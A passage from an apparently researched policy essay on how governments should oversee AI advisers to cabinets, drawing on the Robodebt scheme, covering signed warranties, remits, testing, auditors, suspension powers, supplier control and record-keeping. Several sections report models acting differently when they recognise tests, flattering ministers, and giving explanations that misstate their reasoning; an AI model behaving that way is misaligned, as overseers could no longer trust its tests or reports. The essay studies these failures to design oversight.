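None of the six recommendations requires anyone to seek legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described a stricter rule, which it called the most obvious and effective way to prevent a repetition. Before a measure like Robodebt went to the cabinet committee, a competent independent lawyer would have to give a formal written opinion that it complied with the law, and officials would attach the opinion to the proposal. The Anti-Corruption Commission made this an observation rather than a formal recommendation because it considered the Royal Commission's reforms sufficient.

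It thought that if officials had sought such advice in 2015, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all. That is persuasive only if the lawyer would have known about averaging. Mark Withnell had removed it from the draft, and a lawyer who received his version would have read that the way income was assessed would not change. The lawyer's honest opinion, based on that false description, might have reassured ministers even more than the checklist did.

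Giving the lawyer the costing as well would make this kind of deception harder. A lawyer who saw large savings from a scheme that supposedly didn't change how officials calculated debts would have had good reason to ask where the money came from. Under the Royal Commission's recommendations, the assumptions go to Finance and the legal advice goes to ministers and other departments, but nobody has to compare the two. An AI adviser could make that comparison.

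### A named official for each paper

Any paper that contains an AI adviser's work should carry a warranty, a signed statement by a named official that the paper is accurate, complete and lawful. This limits the diffusion of responsibility because ministers and parliament know from the start whom to question. But a signature alone is not enough, as Finn Pratt's signature on the Robodebt paper showed.

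In a better warranty, the signer would state which passages came from the system, which documents the system was given, which claims a person had checked against the source, and which claims nobody could check. A lawyer would sign for the legal conclusion and a finance official for the costing, since few people are competent to vouch for both.

An official cannot guarantee that a scheme will save $500 million, but can guarantee that the forecast follows from stated assumptions and show what happens if one of them is wrong. Suppose the $500 million comes from 250,000 debts of $2,000 each. If one debt in five is false, the saving falls by 50,000 × $2,000, or $100 million, before the cost of refunds and court cases. A minister who saw this calculation would know to ask how many of the debts might be false.

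The AI adviser may also produce an assessment that no department wrote, as the Emirati system does. An official in the cabinet's secretariat should then sign for it. This official should not work for the minister sponsoring the proposal, and should be able to withhold the assessment without that minister's consent.

### A written remit

A remit lists the tasks the system may do, the material it may use and the people who may consult it. The remit might let the system look for conflicts with existing law, check arithmetic and compare drafts, but forbid it to recommend one option over another unless officials have set out how to weigh savings against harm. Without such limits, a tool that a government bought to summarise papers could end up recommending decisions even though nobody had approved the change.

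The remit should also state whether ministers may use the adviser privately, since a sycophantic system could give each of them a different answer. The simplest rule is that everyone at the meeting receives the same answer and the question that produced it.

Some stages of the process should not involve the adviser. Suppose a model misses a type of legal problem one time in ten. If three departments check a paper independently, each with that failure rate, all three will miss the problem about one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on the same model, they could all miss it one time in ten. Using three different models would help, but probably less than three independent checks would, since models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

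### Testing, and what it can miss

The most useful test for a cabinet adviser is probably to remove a fact on which a sound paper's legality depends and see whether the system flags the omission. Testers also run the unaltered paper to check for false alarms. This tests for the kind of failure that caused most of the harm in the Robodebt paper.

A perfect score on a few dozen tests is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 tests, that chance falls to 5 per cent when

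(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

Fifty tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the system would miss about three flaws in a submission of 51 proposals that each had one. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a failure.

Testers should repeat the whole set of tests whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions, its approved sources or the software that combines its reports. The previous version should stay in use until the new one passes. The tests should cover flattery as well as accuracy, because the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had done well in the company's standard tests.

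Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested. This may not change their behaviour, and it is less of a problem for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. A model that cannot find a missing legal requirement will not find it just because it knows it is being tested. But a test of whether the model withdraws a warning when a minister objects might show only how it behaves when it suspects a test.

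Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by using real papers in the usual format and sending them through the same accounts as ordinary work. Even so, a government should put more trust in checks on live output. Each month, officials could redo a sample of the adviser's work before seeing its answers, then compare the two. This is slow and expensive, but it measures how the system behaves in actual use.

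### An auditor with access

The officials who run an AI adviser will usually want to report that it works. An independent auditor can check their tests, choose different ones and look for patterns across papers that no single signer would see. The Royal Commission suggested a body to audit automated decisions, but it might have no authority over a system that only advises. A government that sets up such a body should explicitly give it authority over advisory systems too.

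An independent overseer can do little without access to information. In 2017 the Ombudsman depended heavily on what the Department of Social Services chose to send him, and the department misled him. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that heads of departments have a legal duty to ensure their staff use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that he get a further power to obtain information, modelled on one the Auditor-General already has, and that a department's own lawyers oversee its replies to him. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the anti-corruption body that these reforms, too, were in place by February 2026.

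An auditor of an AI adviser should at least be able to see the instructions and papers the system was given, question the people who signed, and put new questions to the same version of the model. If the cabinet secretariat supplied only selected examples, the auditor would be in a similar position to the Ombudsman in 2017. The auditor should also report to parliament, because a prime minister who was the only recipient could decide what happened to a report that embarrassed them.

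An auditor with full access could find out whether the system's input included a relevant legal objection that its advice left out. That question has a definite answer. Whether most recommendations were wise is a broader question, and even full access would not let the auditor answer it.

### Power to suspend

Somebody must be able to suspend the adviser quickly. The official who signs for a paper should be able to exclude the system's work from it. A fault that could affect many papers calls for a wider power to suspend the system. The head of the secretariat could hold that power, and the auditor could order a temporary halt if the head does nothing. It would help to agree the triggers in advance, such as a failed test, an unapproved change, or a serious error in a paper that ministers have already relied on.

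There should also be a rule for restarting an adviser after it has been suspended. Human Services paused Robodebt in 2017 and resumed it three months later without fixing the central problem. Anyone who wants to return an adviser to service should have to show the auditor what went wrong and what has changed. They should also identify earlier papers that the same fault may have affected and tell the ministers who relied on them.

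A government has the practical power to switch off an AI adviser only if it can manage without it. A cabinet office that has dismissed its analysts will find it very hard to switch off the adviser in March, with a budget due in May. Keeping enough staff to do the work by hand reduces the savings that made the adviser attractive, and a finance ministry is most likely to cut this part of the arrangement.

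### Who can change the model?

Most governments will probably get their AI adviser from a company. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can alter the model without the government noticing. If the government runs a fixed copy, the company cannot change it without the government's help, but it also cannot repair a fault quickly.

Public services already have trouble with outsourced algorithms. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, has described a social housing tenant who could not challenge her rent because neither a contract nor the law provided access to the outsourced algorithm that calculated it. It also described a retired engineer who knew how to calculate floodplains but could not get his council's outsourced program in a form that let him compare results. Ministers could likewise be unable to check or challenge the advice of their own AI adviser.

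The Pentagon has already designated one American supplier of AI models, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government had refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The dispute began over conditions of use, so it is weak evidence that this supplier would secretly alter a model. But a government that lets its ministers rely on a model should know who can change it, whatever it thinks of the company's motives.

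Taking all control away from the supplier could let a minister's staff rewrite the adviser's instructions so that it leaves out unwelcome warnings, much as Withnell had averaging taken out of a draft. A safer arrangement is to require two approvals. Either the supplier or the government may propose a change, but it takes effect only after the tests are done and an official who did not propose it has then signed for it.

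The contract has to make all this possible. It should:

- fix the version of the model, and require notice before any change to it
- keep earlier versions available, so that an investigator can repeat an old question
- disclose any instructions or restrictions that the supplier has added
- let the government and its auditor test the system, including parts that come from subcontractors
- require the supplier to report faults it discovers through other customers
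- allow the government to suspend the service or leave without losing its records

Canada already requires some of this for systems that support decisions about individuals. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, requires departments that use proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to test the system, or have outsiders test it, for an audit or a court case. Handing over every version may be unrealistic for a very large model that runs only on the supplier's computers. The next best option would be to require the supplier to preserve them.

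### What existing rules cover

Governments' rules for their own use of AI contain most of these duties, but they mainly cover decisions about individuals. Australia's planned law on automated decisions has the same focus.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are good requirements, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness alone is not enough to resist it.

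The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include advice to a cabinet, though it does include assessing whether people qualify for public benefits and helping judges to research and interpret the law. A system that helps a judge apply a benefits rule can therefore count as high-risk, while one that helps ministers write the rule does not. The obligations for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

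Canada's directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision. It sorts systems into four levels of impact, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. But it applies only to administrative decisions, which affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a cabinet's choice between policies would usually fall outside that definition.

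The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Policy advice could meet this definition, but an agency could easily argue that the advice was not a principal basis for a decision because its leaders had many other reasons for it.

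Britain has a clear rule on who is legally responsible. Under the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, the law does not distinguish between decisions by officials and decisions by their minister. Romeo (2026) described the principle in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and called it the core principle under which the civil service still operates.

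If an official exercising a minister's powers adopts a machine's recommendation, the decision seems to be legally the minister's. That prevents anyone from blaming the software in court, but it does not identify who should have checked the recommendation. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) says officials should have "meaningful human control at the right stages", but leaves them to work out what "meaningful" requires.

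The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was talking about the companies that build the most advanced models, but the same two principles would be a reasonable standard for any AI that advised the cabinet committee on AI, which he also announced and will chair.

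### Would the signatures become routine?

A sceptic could object that these signatures and annexes will become routine because ministers have far too much to read. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings strongly support this objection. It found that the cabinet committee worked from Finance's summaries "with usually scant regard to the attachments", and that ministers had neither the time nor, in most cases, the ability to re-examine whether a proposal needed legislation. The objection also applies to the Commission's own proposal to annex a legal opinion, which ministers could ignore as they did other attachments.

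However, much of the benefit of a legal opinion can come before any minister sees it. If the secretariat refuses to put a proposal on the agenda without one, somebody has to ask a lawyer whether the scheme is lawful, which the Human Services officials never did with averaging. The answer can then go into the summary that ministers do read, as one line stating that the measure is lawful, that it is unlawful, or that nobody knows yet.

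The people who sign are a harder problem because they face the same pile of papers. Checking 51 proposals at one hour each takes more than a working week. It makes sense to sort them, with a brief check for extending an existing grant and a full check for anything that cuts payments, creates debts or relies on automation. The sorting needs an independent check, since Robodebt's designers presented the scheme as a minor change. Officials should also not let the AI adviser fill in the checklist, because they would then be using its output to certify its own work.

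Surprise inspections could help to keep signers honest. Suppose a reviewer picks 5 of the 51 proposals at random in each budget and redoes the checks. Any one bad paper has only about a 10 per cent chance of being picked, so this would be poor protection against a single scheme like Robodebt. But take an official who carelessly signs one bad paper in each of ten budgets. The chance that the reviewer picks at least one of them is

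1 − (46/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

Those odds might well change how carefully people sign, if the inspections happen before the signatories leave government. Most of the officials who broke the code of conduct over Robodebt had left the public service before anyone could penalise them.

Another signature would not have eased the timetable or the pressure from above that Withnell faced. An official in that position needs to be able to write "not yet checked" and send the paper up anyway. The Australian government has already agreed that a proposal may state that its legal position is unresolved. Ministers would have to accept such statements about measures they want, even in the middle of a budget.

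## What records should be kept, and who may read them?

Both the official who signs off on an AI adviser's work and the auditor who checks it years later depend on the records kept. The Australian and Dutch inquiries had strong legal powers but still found gaps. Some important conversations had left no record, and officials had left some important documents unfinished.

### Records the inquiries needed

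In October 2014, Human Services officials described income averaging to their Social Services colleagues in several informal meetings. The meetings had no agenda and nobody took minutes, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. Investigators therefore had to ask people, up to eleven years later, what they had made clear to each other.

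A mistake is much easier to trace when it is written down. In June 2014 the Human Services branch behind the scheme wrote in a minute that "legislation itself is not a barrier", on the grounds that a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. That section allowed it only in specific circumstances. Because the minute survived, the Royal Commission could identify which provision the officials had misread.

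Keeping a document is not enough if the people making the decision don't see it. Human Services also had an analysis from 2014 in which just over 95 per cent of debts based on averaging differed from the amount an officer had calculated by hand. The cabinet committee approved the scheme from a paper that did not mention averaging.

Legal advice is hard to interpret without the question that prompted it. When Social Services finally gave the Ombudsman its 2014 advice, it withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which described the scheme. The Royal Commission, whose findings the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, concluded that the department did this deliberately. The department was telling the Ombudsman that the advice concerned a different proposal, and the instructions would have shown that this was untrue.

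Critical advice about the scheme was also left in draft. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz emailed Social Services draft advice that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. Nobody had it finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. A year earlier the consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report on the scheme for Human Services. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, then the department's secretary, decided not to have it finalised and delivered, and inferred that she thought it would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that she had not acted corruptly.

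The Dutch committee had similar difficulties. According to the House of Representatives, all the ministries the committee examined had sub-standard systems for managing information, and they differed greatly in how they recorded what ministers said. Officials struggled to reconstruct, even for their own ministers, how the government had run the childcare allowance. The committee thought the reconstruction was still incomplete.

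Dutch ministries also withheld documents they did have. They could withhold "personal policy views", the opinions that individual officials express in internal discussions. The committee accepted that this is sometimes legitimate, but found that ministries regularly applied the exception too broadly. An AI adviser has no personal views to protect, though officials might claim the same protection for its output once they have edited it.

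### What the two governments changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, Social Services and Services Australia either have it finalised or record why they have not (recommendations 19.5 and 19.6). Under that rule, the Clayton Utz draft would have had to be finalised, or the reason for not finalising it recorded, by mid-November 2018, ten months before the Solicitor-General's advice.

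Three months is too long to leave a draft unfinished during a budget. Social Services' lawyers gave their first advice on 18 December 2014, and the cabinet committee approved the scheme 97 days later. Under a three-month limit, a draft that arrived on 18 December could have stayed unfinished until the week before the committee met. The government accepted both recommendations, but Services Australia's own standards are stricter. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under those standards staff are expected to finalise a draft before anyone relies on it for a decision.

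Under Recommendation 21.4, the Ombudsman should log his communications with a department during any investigation he starts himself, and he now requires his investigators to do so. Recommendation 23.8 was much broader. It called for the Australian Public Service Commission to set out how officials should record their major decisions and conversations, and to provide training on this. The government accepted this too, but the steps it listed were a communications strategy, existing training and a new online module. These may well help, especially as the strategy covers ministers' offices, but they do not amount to a new standard. By February 2026 the log was in place, as were most of the reforms for government lawyers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission gave no status for 23.8.

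In January 2021, responding to the parliamentary committee, the Dutch government went a step further and promised to publish the notes in which officials advise ministers on a decision. That July, ministers began sending these "decision notes" to parliament with the letters and bills they concerned. MPs can now compare what a minister tells them with what officials told the minister. But the practice covers only notes that reach a minister, so it would not have exposed Sandra Palmen's memo. It would also be better judged by whether the notes still contain advice that a minister would rather not have received than by how many are published.

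### One piece of AI advice, field by field

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The proposal covers agencies whose decisions the courts can review, but a cabinet secretariat could borrow the idea. One file would describe the system, and a short record for each piece of advice would refer to that file.

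The invented example below concerns a plan to recover housing payments from people whose average rent over a year was lower than they had declared.

| Field | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | "Can measure 14 start in July? 100 words." Housing policy branch, 4 March, 10:12 | Whether the question was narrow or leading |
| Standing instructions | Set 12: compare proposals with current law, list conflicts, do not recommend options | Whether anyone had told the system to leave things out |
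| Model version and settings | Fixed copy installed 9 January; low randomness; search tool version 7 | How to run the question again |
| Sources retrieved | Draft proposal of 2 March; the housing payments statute. Legal advice of 20 February found, but access blocked | What the system did not have |
| Every draft | Draft 1 warns that the statute refers to rent paid each fortnight, so averaging may be unlawful. Draft 2 follows the request "shorter, focus on timing" and has no warning | Where the warning disappeared |
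| Human edits | Analyst changes "could start in July" to "can start in July", 11:40. Reason: "clearer" | Who changed the meaning |
| Checks and signature | Branch manager signs: dates checked, law not checked | Who answers for what |
| Who relied on it, and for what | Finance copies the sentence into the ministers' summary, 5 March. On 11 March the committee decides that no bill is needed | Which decisions to look at again |

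The ministers in this example read only that the measure can start in July. Someone with the full record could see that the system never had the legal advice, that the warning was lost when someone asked for a shorter answer, and that an analyst then made the remaining sentence more confident. Everyone involved may have acted honestly. Without the discarded draft, an investigator might conclude that the system had missed the legal problem, and the government might replace a model that had worked properly.

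The software should fill in most of the fields, because busy officials will not. It should also log deletions and store the record where the adviser's users cannot alter it. A log of edits would have shown at once who removed the 2014 legal advice from the draft letter to the Ombudsman.

The last field is the hardest to complete automatically, because software cannot determine what persuaded a minister. The cabinet's notetakers could list the AI assessments the committee had before it for each decision, without recording who argued for what.

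Storage would cost almost nothing. Suppose officials put 20 questions to the adviser about each of 51 proposals, and each exchange, with its drafts, runs to 5,000 words:

51 × 20 × 5,000 = 5.1 million words

That is about 30 megabytes of plain text, which is easy to store, but one person reading 250 words a minute would need 340 hours to read it. A record that nobody can search is of little use, so each one needs a number linking it to the proposal, the decision and any later version of the advice.

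### Asking the same question again

If a government keeps the model, investigators can put the original question to it again, but they may get a different answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. After "The measure is", the model might give "lawful" a probability of 60 per cent and "probably" 30 per cent. The rest of the answer then depends on which one the software picks.

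Setting the randomness to zero makes the software always choose the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A shared server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of addition. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which token ranks as most likely.

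In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different replies. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together had no effect, all 1,000 replies were identical. A government that runs its own fixed copy of a model could do the same, though the model would run somewhat slower.

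Reproducing the advice exactly also requires the same sources, instructions and earlier conversation. Keeping the same model isn't enough if the system searched a database that has since changed. The record should therefore contain the text of each source as the system received it, because a link may later lead to something else.

When an exact repeat is impossible, investigators can still learn something by asking many times, though much less by asking only once. Say the original advice contained no legal warning, but 20 repeats all contain one. If the chance of a warning were 86 per cent, 20 in a row would occur only about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the real chance is probably higher. The original omission would then have been unusual, and the investigators should look for something that was different that day, such as a missing source.

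### Asking the model why

The adviser's explanation of a recommendation may not describe how it actually produced that recommendation, so a record that files the explanation as the adviser's reasons may be inaccurate.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the model had not done the sum that way.

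Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a department would have to test its own model to find out.

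An algorithmic adviser might favour a proposal because it was told which minister wants it, but give value for money as the reason. Investigators can check this by removing the minister's name and asking again several times. The record should still include the model's explanations and any written reasoning, because officials may have relied on them, but it should label them as model output.

### Why the public could not see the Robodebt papers

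Section 34 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act exempts documents created mainly for submission to the cabinet. It also covers the cabinet's official records, briefings written mainly to advise a minister on a submission, and drafts of all of these, according to an Australian Senate committee report. The government does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The National Archives normally opens cabinet records after 20 years, so the 2015 papers would have become public in January 2036.

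Campaigners tried to get the minute that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which recorded advice that Robodebt needed legislation. Services Australia refused on the ground that the government had never officially disclosed the cabinet's role in approving the scheme. Darren O'Donovan (2023), an administrative lawyer, describes the consequences in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?*. Ministers were defending averaging as an unfortunate result of people's failure to respond, he writes, while the secret documents showed that it was part of the design.

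Justin Warren, an IT expert, spent more than six years trying to obtain the scheme's business case and budget assumptions. The Information Commissioner granted him access to some of them, but he then lost at the tribunal. In November 2023, years after the scheme had ended, a Federal Court judge (McElwaine, 2023) refused confidentiality for the documents that the Royal Commission had already received in part.

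According to The Canberra Times' *A functioning FOI system could have stopped robodebt in its tracks*, Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, thought releasing documents earlier would have revealed both the legal advice and the fact that cabinet never heard about it. The title is a little optimistic, since the government kept the scheme going through months of bad press in 2017. But the scheme would have been far harder to defend if a minute signed by a minister had been released.

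Holmes proposed repealing section 34. The Act's other exemptions, such as the one for national security, would still have applied to cabinet papers. Hamilton (2023) quotes her view that being a cabinet document "should not, by itself" justify secrecy. Holmes also wanted the *Cabinet Handbook* to require an identifiable public interest reason for keeping all or part of a paper confidential.

The government refused this recommendation but accepted the other 56, at least in principle. It argued that the cabinet needs frank advice and that ministers must be able to disagree in private before presenting a united front. That is a good reason to protect a record of who said what at the meeting, but a much weaker reason to hide a costing or a statement of whether a scheme needs a new law.

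### A bill that would have widened the secrecy

In September 2025 the government instead introduced a bill that would have exempted any document for which submission to the cabinet was "a substantial purpose", even if it was not the main one. A digest from the Australian parliamentary library records overwhelming criticism of the bill. The Attorney-General's Department noted that agencies used the cabinet exemption in only 1 per cent of decisions. The exemption therefore affects few requests, but those can involve documents as important as the Robodebt minute.

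The bill failed in the Senate. On 5 March 2026 Senator Katy Gallagher moved to withdraw it because it lacked support, though she said the government remained committed to reform (OpenAustralia, 2026). InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to "staunch opposition". The Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) page now lists the bill as not proceeding, so the older test still applies.

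The difference between the tests would matter for an AI adviser. Under the present law, an assessment written for one cabinet submission would be exempt, as would its drafts. The adviser's standing instructions and test results serve all its tasks, so it would be harder to argue that officials created them mainly for one submission. Under the wider test, a department could more easily have kept those secret too.

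### Published cabinet papers and ministers' chatbot logs

New Zealand has shown that a cabinet can work with much less secrecy. Ministers still argue in private, but since 2019 the government has normally published cabinet papers within 30 business days of a final decision, removing passages where there is good reason to withhold them.

If Australia had followed that rule, the Robodebt paper would probably have come out by the middle of 2015. The paper did not mention averaging, so publication alone would not have exposed the scheme. But it gave an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change, and welfare lawyers could have compared that assurance with the first letters based on averages when they arrived.

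Britain's release of technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT exchanges in March 2025 showed that freedom of information law can cover a minister's conversations with a chatbot. New Scientist first asked for his whole chat history, and his department refused because it mixed personal and official use. The magazine then asked only for what he had written in his official role, and got it. His questions covered podcasts, small businesses and the meaning of terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion". Later that year, the American broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials in Washington State.

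The National Archives of Australia has taken a similar view. It treats what agencies create with AI in the course of their work as Commonwealth records, which they must manage under the same law as letters and emails. The practical difficulty, as with the Kyle request, is that if ministers put official questions to a chatbot through a personal account, their department may not hold the answers, and somebody has to separate the private exchanges from the official ones. Ministers could avoid most of this by using an official account for official questions.

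### Does openness make advice timid?

Many senior officials think freedom of information law discourages candour. Peter Shergold, a former head of the Australian public service, wrote in a 2015 review that it had become "a significant barrier to frank written advice". He thought officials responded by writing less down, which left patchy records and badly argued decisions. The Australian Public Service Commission made the same case to the Senate committee and cited Robodebt as an example of what happens when people avoid putting serious risks in writing.

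Robodebt is a poor example for that purpose, because the key papers were already secret. O'Donovan calls the scheme "the ideal control experiment". The people who devised it were not frank, even though cabinet confidentiality protected their proposal, as they knew, and many of the legal advices had a separate protection. Holmes reported seeing no sign in the ministerial briefs or cabinet papers of a habit of candour that disclosure might damage. The frankest writing came from more junior officials, such as the policy officer who emailed colleagues in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with legislation.

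"Control experiment" is too strong, since nobody can know what the same officials would have written under a more open law, and they might have written even less. But the case shows that secrecy is not enough to produce frank advice, and it suggests that officials worried more about their superiors than about the newspapers. Andrew Podger, a former Public Service Commissioner, also argues that things other than information law inhibit frank advice. According to the digest, he sees no evidence that the existing, conditional protection for officials' deliberations has made their advice less frank.

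The argument that disclosure discourages candour applies more to the questions put to an AI adviser than to its answers. The prospect of a headline will not make software soften a warning, though people could change its instructions so that it does. But a minister who expects every question to appear in the press may not ask, "What is the worst thing about my own scheme?" That would be a loss, and it would be worse if the minister asked on a private phone, where the exchange might not be recorded.

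### Different readers at different times

Most of this conflict goes away if different people can read the record at different times. One workable arrangement would be:

| Reader | When | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | At once | Everything, including legal advice and blocked sources |
| A small parliamentary committee, in confidence | Once the cabinet has decided | Any record it asks for |
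| The public | Within 30 business days of the decision | The model version, standing instructions and test results; the legal position; the assumptions behind the costing |
| The public | After three years | The questions, drafts, human edits and full advice |

An auditor needs immediate access to the records because a fault in the system may already be affecting the next paper. The early public release leaves out the questions put to the system, so a minister can explore an awkward idea without it becoming public a month later. The release should include test results but not the test questions, which a supplier could use to train the model to pass.

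The three-year wait is a judgement, but Robodebt gives some reason for it. The full record would have become public in March 2018, three years after the cabinet committee's approval and about 20 months before the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. A five-year wait would have ended in March 2020, after the scheme collapsed. An Australian parliament can also last no longer than three years, so ministers would usually have faced an election before their questions were published, though voters might reasonably want to read them before voting.

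Some material, such as personal details, defence plans or a negotiating position, would need longer protection. The minister should have to ask an independent reviewer for the extension and give a reason specific to the passage. A "cabinet" label should not be enough, because officials would then overuse it.

The parliamentary committee is the weakest part of the arrangement. The government's own members might control it, and an opposition MP who finds something alarming could not talk about it. It would help to let any two members from different parties call for a record, and to let the committee publish a one-sentence finding without the supporting papers. In 2015 that finding could have read, "Officials advised that this measure needs new legislation, and the cabinet paper does not mention it."

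## How can disagreement with the adviser be recorded and acted on?

A good record lets investigators find an ignored warning years later, but it would be better if someone had to address the warning before the decision. Social Services told Human Services in writing in January 2015 that averaging had no basis in law. Sandra Palmen put her advice in a memo, but in both cases the recipients were free not to act on the objection.

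A right to object is weak unless somebody must reply to the objection. The consequence of not replying also matters, because if the proposal can go ahead anyway, its supporters have good reason to stay silent.

### What Robodebt's frontline staff said

In the podcast episode *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, Colleen Taylor, who was a compliance officer at Human Services, recalls a 2015 briefing where her team learned that the department would raise debts by averaging tax office data. The staff wondered how that could work, since they had always tried to avoid averaging. She was speaking years later, but her account fits the department's earlier practice of averaging only as a last resort.

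In January 2017, during heavy news coverage of the scheme, the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor received the email, according to The Canberra Times. Campbell was repeating, almost exactly, the assurance that had misled the cabinet committee, this time to people who knew from their own work that it was wrong. Taylor wrote to Campbell in February, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Human Services resumed the scheme in April. Taylor and other public servants later told the Royal Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

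Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, also objected that year. He asked Human Services to "cease and desist" using tax data until it could give an assurance about how it was using the data. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reported that Human Services itself replied and insisted on carrying on.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about such warnings. Services Australia should set up "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when it designs new programs (13.1). It should also give staff better ways to send feedback, which managers should review and respond to (13.2). The government set aside $22 million over four years for its whole response to the Commission, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). In the Department of Social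 Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, the outgoing minister, Bill Shorten, said that frontline staff were now being consulted on new programs. He was describing his own record, so this is weak evidence that managers listen.

Recommendation 13.2 at least calls for a response, but it sets no deadline and gives staff no one else to turn to if managers ignore them.

Frontline staff would not normally see an AI adviser's work, because cabinet papers are secret. Officials could still describe a proposed method to a few experienced compliance officers without showing them the paper. If staff find a fault after the policy starts, their report should go to the official who signed for the original advice as well as to their own managers.

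### How a British official makes a minister answer

The most senior official in a British government department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to parliament for its spending. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, that official must test significant proposals against four standards:

- **Regularity:** the spending has a legal basis and the necessary approval from parliament and the Treasury.
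- **Propriety:** it meets the standards of conduct that parliament expects.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out accurately and on time.

If a proposal fails a standard, the official first tries to change it so that it passes. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a **ministerial direction**, a formal written instruction to proceed, and specifies which standard the proposal fails. Once the direction is given, the official must carry it out. The official also sends the papers to the Treasury, two parliamentary committees and the head of the National Audit Office, and publishes them unless the public interest requires secrecy.

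The minister has no deadline for answering the official's request for a direction, but hardly needs one, because the official should not go ahead without the direction. A minister who ignores the request therefore delays their own policy.

For example, on 13 April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, wrote to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, about the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda (*Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel*, 2022). He considered the plan regular, proper and feasible, but thought it would be good value only if it deterred people from crossing the Channel. He did not believe anyone could obtain enough evidence that it would, though he added that it might still work.

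Patel replied the same day. In her *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft* (2022), she accepted that nobody could model the deterrent effect accurately in advance, but argued that costs would keep rising and people would keep dying if the government waited for such evidence. She directed him to proceed, and the government published both letters three days later.

The legal commentator David Allen Green (2022) pointed out in *What the Home Secretary’s Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies* that a direction shows that the official wants the minister to take responsibility for the decision, not that the policy is wrong or unlawful.

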